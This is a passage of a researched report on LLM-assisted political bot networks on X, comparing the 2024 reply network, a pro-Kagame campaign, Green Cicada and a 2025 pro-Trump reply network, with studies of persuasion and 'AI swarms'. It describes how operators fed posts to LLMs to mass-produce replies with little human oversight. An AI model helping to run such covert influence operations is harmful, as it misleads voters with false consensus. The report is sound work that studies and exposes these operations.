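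Warren acknowledged that he had not seen any of the several attempts at this adopted well, but he pointed out that few people had used LLMs three years earlier. Another difficulty is that the proof would cover the account's owner but not the author of its posts. In the same interview, Linvill described a Rwandan campaign that borrowed real people's accounts and filled them with AI-written material, and those accounts would pass the check. If nobody can trace a proof, the system also needs some other way to stop one person from using it on hundreds of accounts.

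Warren also wants platforms or independent groups to add context to what people see. He describes himself as close to a "free speech extremist" and considers adding context different from restricting speech. He compared it to Amazon's work on fake reviews, which shoppers don't have the time or information to spot themselves.

X already does something similar with Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections that appear only if contributors who have often disagreed with each other find them helpful. Fernández cited research in which users reposted a post 61% less often once it had a note. The median note appeared five hours after the post during the first days of the Israel-Hamas conflict, a period Fernández chose to show how fast notes could be. Warren said that professional fact-checks are slower still. His colleague Morgan Wack had found that they typically take three or four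 times as long to appear as a false claim takes to reach about 75% of its spread.

Faster Community Notes would have done little about the 2024 reply network. Most of its replies contained no factual error to correct, and few volunteers would write a note for a post with several dozen views. Readers needed information about the account behind the reply, which nobody could give them until someone discovered the network.

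Operators can also turn defenses like these against their targets. Warren described campaigns that aimed obvious fake accounts at a topic so that the platform would suppress it. He said Pinterest had removed a topic entirely after such a campaign. Operators could abuse account labels in the same way, by having clumsy bots praise an opponent in the hope that the platform would also label the opponent's real supporters.

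## What similar networks and experiments show

### Was it the first?

Collier's claim that the 2024 network was the first clearly documented case of its kind can be true only if it is limited to networks that post replies. Researchers had already described two other political networks on X that used LLMs, and Linvill and Warren had helped to expose one of them.

Another network supported Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, ahead of the country's July 2024 election. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) described it in June, more than three months before *Digital Yard Signs*. According to VOA, at least 464 accounts had posted 650,000 times since January using LLMs and AI-generated images. That is five times as many posts as the 2024 reply network made, from a third fewer accounts. A researcher who works with the Media Forensics Hub wrote on allAfrica (2024) that the accounts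 flooded discussions of Rwanda Classified, a journalistic investigation into the government's treatment of its critics.

The Rwandan operators used their LLM differently, though. According to OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024), they had ChatGPT write short comments in batches on a few themes. Many accounts sometimes posted the same comment. The American operator gave the LLM one real post at a time and asked for a reply to it. OpenAI drew the same distinction in another case, in which fake accounts attacked the foundation of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Those comments appeared under other people's posts, but OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) notes that "they were not generated as replies."

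Green Cicada is harder to reconcile with Collier's claim. CyberCX (2024), an Australian security firm, exposed and named the network of at least 5,000 accounts on August 13, seven weeks before the Clemson report. The network used an LLM to reword real users' posts and published the results as new posts and replies, mostly about divisive issues in American politics. CyberCX thought the system was still experimental, and most of the accounts were dormant.

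The claim therefore holds only in a narrow sense, that the 2024 reply network is the earliest of these cases in which researchers showed an LLM answering individual posts on behalf of particular candidates. Others may have done it sooner. Collier reported that a US intelligence official said in September 2024 that Iran and especially Russia had AI bots replying to users, but would not discuss the scale or give details.

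### The networks that followed

The pro-Trump accounts that Elise Thomas found in November 2024 had a more elaborate structure, in which a few accounts with detailed personas produced content and the rest amplified it. Thomas told DW that there were at least several dozen accounts, many with blue check marks, and that X removed them "unusually rapidly" after they were exposed. They don't seem to have drawn much genuine engagement before then.

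Alethea, a company that sells software for tracking online manipulation, followed a network in 2025 that looks much more like the one Linvill and Warren described. Its report, *PromptPasta* (2025), covers at least 400 accounts that posted only replies, usually within 5 to 15 minutes. Together they averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account. One account posted an error message that Alethea reproduced word for word with Google's Gemini, which suggests but doesn't prove that the operator used that model.

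The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports that the research collective Antibot4Navalny found a higher number of accounts, more than 1,360. Alethea treats this as further research on the network it had already identified, so adding the two figures would probably count many accounts twice.

The Insider reports that the network "received 123,000 replies" and 4.7 million views. The accounts posted only replies, so 123,000 is more likely the number they posted than the number they received. Alethea's figure of 390 posts a day is consistent with this, as it would come to about 117,000 over the ten months that Antibot4Navalny studied. If so, each reply averaged about 38 views, close to the "several dozen" for a typical post in 2024. Nearly half of the 2025 posts received likes or comments, a far higher rate than the earlier network's one like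 or repost per 23 posts. However, the earlier figure leaves out comments, and other bots may have supplied some of the later engagement.

The similarities between the 2024 network and the 2025 accounts are worth investigating, but they fall well short of showing that the same operator ran both. Most of the 2025 accounts dated from around the time the Clemson report and Collier's story came out. They also praised Frank LaRose, whom the first network had backed in Ohio's Senate primary. But LaRose is a senior state official whom many Republicans might want to promote, and the 2025 accounts looked different from those in the first network. Their operator created most of them in batches on the same dates, often gave them stolen photographs, and ran them mainly during American business hours on weekdays.

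Green Cicada's operators seem to have tried to solve a problem the other networks shared, the lack of followers on new accounts. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) examined AI-assisted accounts posing as people in Australia, the United States and the Philippines. Crikey, an Australian news site, reported that all 27 of the "Australian" accounts had been stolen from real people. They averaged 650 followers, and a few had between 3,000 and 68,000, but they still received little engagement. ASPI's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026) notes that X suspended the network after Crikey asked about it, much as X had acted after Collier's email in 2024.

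| Network | Accounts found | LLM | What the accounts did | Audience | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 reply network | 686 | Probably OpenAI's, then Dolphin | One-off replies about politics and sport | Several dozen views for a typical post | Unknown, probably American |
| Pro-Kagame network, 2024 | 464 | OpenAI's | Mass-produced praise with hashtags | Single-digit likes, shares or replies at most | People in Rwanda |
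| Green Cicada, 2024 | 5,000, mostly dormant | Probably a Chinese-language model | Reworded and amplified divisive posts | Unlikely to have much influence, in CyberCX's view | Strong links to China |
| Thomas's network, 2024 | Several dozen or more | OpenAI's | A few lead personas and many amplifiers | Little genuine engagement | Unknown |
| Pro-Trump network, 2025 | 400 to 1,360 | Possibly Gemini | Replies only, usually within 15 minutes | About 38 views per reply | Unknown |
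| Green Cicada, 2026 | 130 | Unnamed | Posed as locals, partly through stolen accounts | Little engagement | Very likely in China |

The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to its activity. The largest network was mostly inactive, while the 464 pro-Kagame accounts averaged about 1,400 posts each. It is also unclear how many of those posts an LLM wrote, because OpenAI confirmed only that the number was at least in the thousands.

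The pro-Kagame network may have had the best results, because of its hashtags. OpenAI saw some of the hashtags the network promoted reach X's top ten trends in Rwanda, where people who followed none of its accounts could see them. But the ruling party's official account was promoting one of the same hashtags to more than 300,000 followers, so nobody can tell how much the bots contributed. OpenAI rated the operation as potentially a 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own circle. The 2024 reply network would probably score a 1 or a 2.

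Researchers have had more trouble identifying operators than finding accounts. Lawfare explains that when a campaign exists only on social media, most credible attributions to governments come from platforms or law enforcement, which have data that outsiders lack. OpenAI could link the pro-Kagame comments to individuals in Rwanda who were its customers, but it did not name the government as the sponsor, though VOA did. On its *Hub Reports* page, the Media Forensics Hub calls the campaign "aligned" with the ruling party, and the public evidence does not support a stronger claim.

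The location data that X now displays for some accounts has exposed users who falsely claimed to be American. The Insider describes a large group of AI-assisted accounts that claimed to be in Boston but were based in Vietnam. Some accounts in such groups slipped into Vietnamese or Burmese. An American persona and pro-Trump opinions are therefore weak evidence of an American operator. The case for a domestic operator in 2024 rests on the network's interest in an Arizona House primary, which is more unusual.

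### Why the 2025 accounts contradicted one another

The 2025 network generally supported the Trump administration until it divided over the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. In May and June, about 140 of its accounts posted about the files. Many praised Donald Trump, Attorney General Pam Bondi and FBI Director Kash Patel for promising to release them. On July 7, the Justice Department announced that it would not release an Epstein "client list." Some accounts then defended the decision while others attacked Bondi and Trump. One account that had praised Bondi began alleging a cover-up. Another part of the network kept praising Trump's press secretary for transparency.

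Alethea's explanation is that the LLM followed the wider conversation instead of a script. The accounts only replied, so the text of each reply would have depended on the operator's instructions and the post it answered. If the instructions were to write as a loyal Trump supporter, the replies would have been consistent until July 7, because someone could support Trump and look forward to the files. After that, real Trump supporters disagreed with each other, and the instructions fit both sides. A model trained before the announcement would also have had no information about it beyond the post, unless the operator supplied the news. Its replies could easily have agreed with an angry influencer in one thread and a loyal one in the next.

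Confusion is a simpler explanation for the network's contradictions than staged arguments, though this is an inference because nobody has published the operator's instructions. The operator might have wanted the accounts to argue so that they looked more genuine, but they were inconsistent even on subjects where a staged argument would have had little point. Some praised the television host Rachel Maddow, others criticized her, and at least one did both. Accounts also confused a voter registration bill with the debate over transgender athletes.

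The accounts Thomas found had similar problems. Some argued with themselves, and one contradicted a false claim Elon Musk had made about election fraud. Thomas guessed that OpenAI's safeguards were responsible, which would mean the company influenced what the campaign posted.

An operator who automates replies this way chooses the targets and the instructions but doesn't see each reply before it goes out. General instructions take little work because they cover any topic, but they fail when the persona's own side is divided. An instruction to support Trump would not have reliably produced the 2024 reply network's attacks on Bernie Moreno, Trump's choice in Ohio, so the operator had presumably told the LLM which candidate to back. Anyone can control replies this way, but a person has to follow each race and update the instructions as it changes.

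### Was the network an "AI swarm"?

Much of the current concern is about systems that would manage this work themselves. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that has persistent identities and memory, coordinates toward shared goals while varying its tone and content, adapts in real time to engagement and people's responses, needs minimal human oversight, and can operate across platforms.

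The 2024 reply network fits the second property best. Hundreds of accounts pushed the same candidates in different words. But it is doubtful that the accounts coordinated among themselves, since one operator sending them all similar instructions would produce the same pattern. The network also seems to have needed little day-to-day oversight, because nobody caught the posts that revealed an LLM had written them. A person probably still picked the targets and some of the profile designs.

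Each account in the network kept a name and a profile, but there is no evidence of memory. The leaked notes mention the post the LLM was answering and the operator's instructions, but none of the published ones mentions what the account had said before. An account could have had a memory that never leaked, but it would have had little use for one because it never continued a conversation.

The network showed little real-time adaptation. It matched each reply to the post above it, which older bots with fixed scripts could not do, but it did not respond to anyone who answered. There is also no sign that it adjusted its replies based on likes or views. It switched from attacking Moreno to attacking Sherrod Brown after the Ohio primary, but a person could have made that change in a minute, and the election calendar alone could explain it.

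It is unknown whether the network could operate across platforms. Linvill and Warren found evidence of it only on X, but the definition of a swarm is based on what it can do, and the operator may never have tried other platforms.

The network was therefore closer to a mail merge, the office software that fills in a form letter for each recipient, than to a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about abilities it lacked, such as testing huge numbers of messages to see which work, or settling into a community for years. But they also warn about false consensus, the impression that many independent people agree. They acknowledge that rudimentary botnets can already create it to some extent, and the 2024 network had everything it needed to attempt it.

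### What experiments show about persuasion

The best evidence on how an LLM affects a propagandist's work comes from DC Weekly, the Russia-linked fake news site whose AI prompts sometimes leaked. Until September 20, 2023, the site copied articles from other sites, changing little except the publication's name. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which Linvill and Warren co-authored, compared the site before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles published between April and November.

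The site's daily output after the switch was 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used its busier months as the baseline because the site had slowed down just before the switch, and comparing with that slower period would have exaggerated the gain. They couldn't rule out that other changes inside the operation at the same time contributed to the increase.

They also found that the content became broader. Software estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the entropy of that mixture:

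$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is topic $i$'s share of the article. An article about a single topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as the topics' shares become more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or about 55%. This measures variety within each article, so a site that published single-topic articles on 28 different subjects would still score zero. The change in sources is more direct evidence of breadth. DC Weekly had relied on a few highly partisan outlets whose slant it could copy. With an LLM to add the slant, it could also use mainstream articles and translate Russian state media.

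Wack and colleagues then tested whether the site's articles became less persuasive when it used an LLM to produce more of them. They showed American adults ten articles from each period about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and analyzed responses from 880 people. Readers rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. People who read articles from either period agreed with the claims substantially more than people who had not read them. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the site's credibility barely changed.

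Applying this result to the 2024 reply network would be a mistake. The participants read an entire article at the researchers' request and then answered questions about its argument. Someone scrolling through a thread may look at a reply for half a second, and a one-line reply has no room for the facts and quotations that make an article convincing. If Linvill and Warren are right to compare the replies to yard signs, the replies were meant to make a candidate look popular, which the survey did not measure.

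Experiments with conversations are even further removed from the network's replies. Schroeder and colleagues cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which LLMs shifted deep-seated beliefs in the laboratory. Participants talked with the LLM, so it could respond to their reasons for holding a belief. Even in 2024, though, bots on X could do more than post one-off replies. OpenAI found a gambling spam operation it called Bet Bot, which used replies about sport as cover and apparently exchanged private messages with real people. Many of those people were skeptical or said they did not gamble online.

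The closest comparison is Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll farm whose human staff posed as Americans on Twitter during the 2016 election and reached people in their ordinary feeds. A 2023 study by Eady and colleagues, as summarized by Schroeder and colleagues, found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The study could have missed a small effect, and the Russians also wanted to spread distrust, which is harder to measure. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that the 2024 reply network, with its few million views, changed many votes. Its views may have been just as concentrated, among heavy readers of political threads.

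An experiment suited to this network would show people real threads with and without planted replies, then ask how popular they thought each candidate was. It would need to repeat the exposure over weeks, since a single reply isn't expected to have an effect.

### Better bots, small audiences

"Bad actors are just learning how to do this now," Linvill told Collier in 2024. "They're definitely going to get better at it." They have since improved in some respects. Alethea found at least one leaked error message among the 2025 accounts, whereas the earlier network's posts had often included Dolphin's name. Ella Murray, who led the 2026 Green Cicada report, told Crikey that AI can fix the grammatical errors and poor translations that used to expose Chinese accounts. The stolen profiles came with histories and followers that a new persona would lack.

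Similar networks have mostly not gained larger audiences. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a company study of Russian and Chinese fake accounts over three years up to 2026, found that the typical account received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. The 2024 reply network's rate falls within that range. However, each year an average of about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers received 17 to 22 engagements per post, many of them from real people.

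These exceptions suggest that the next operator would need an audience. These networks stayed obscure because they lacked people who wanted to hear from them, and LLMs don't solve that by making text easier to produce. An operator still has to steal, buy or slowly build a following. If LLMs become good at holding conversations and building a following over months, the low engagement in the cases known so far will be a poor guide to how future networks perform.
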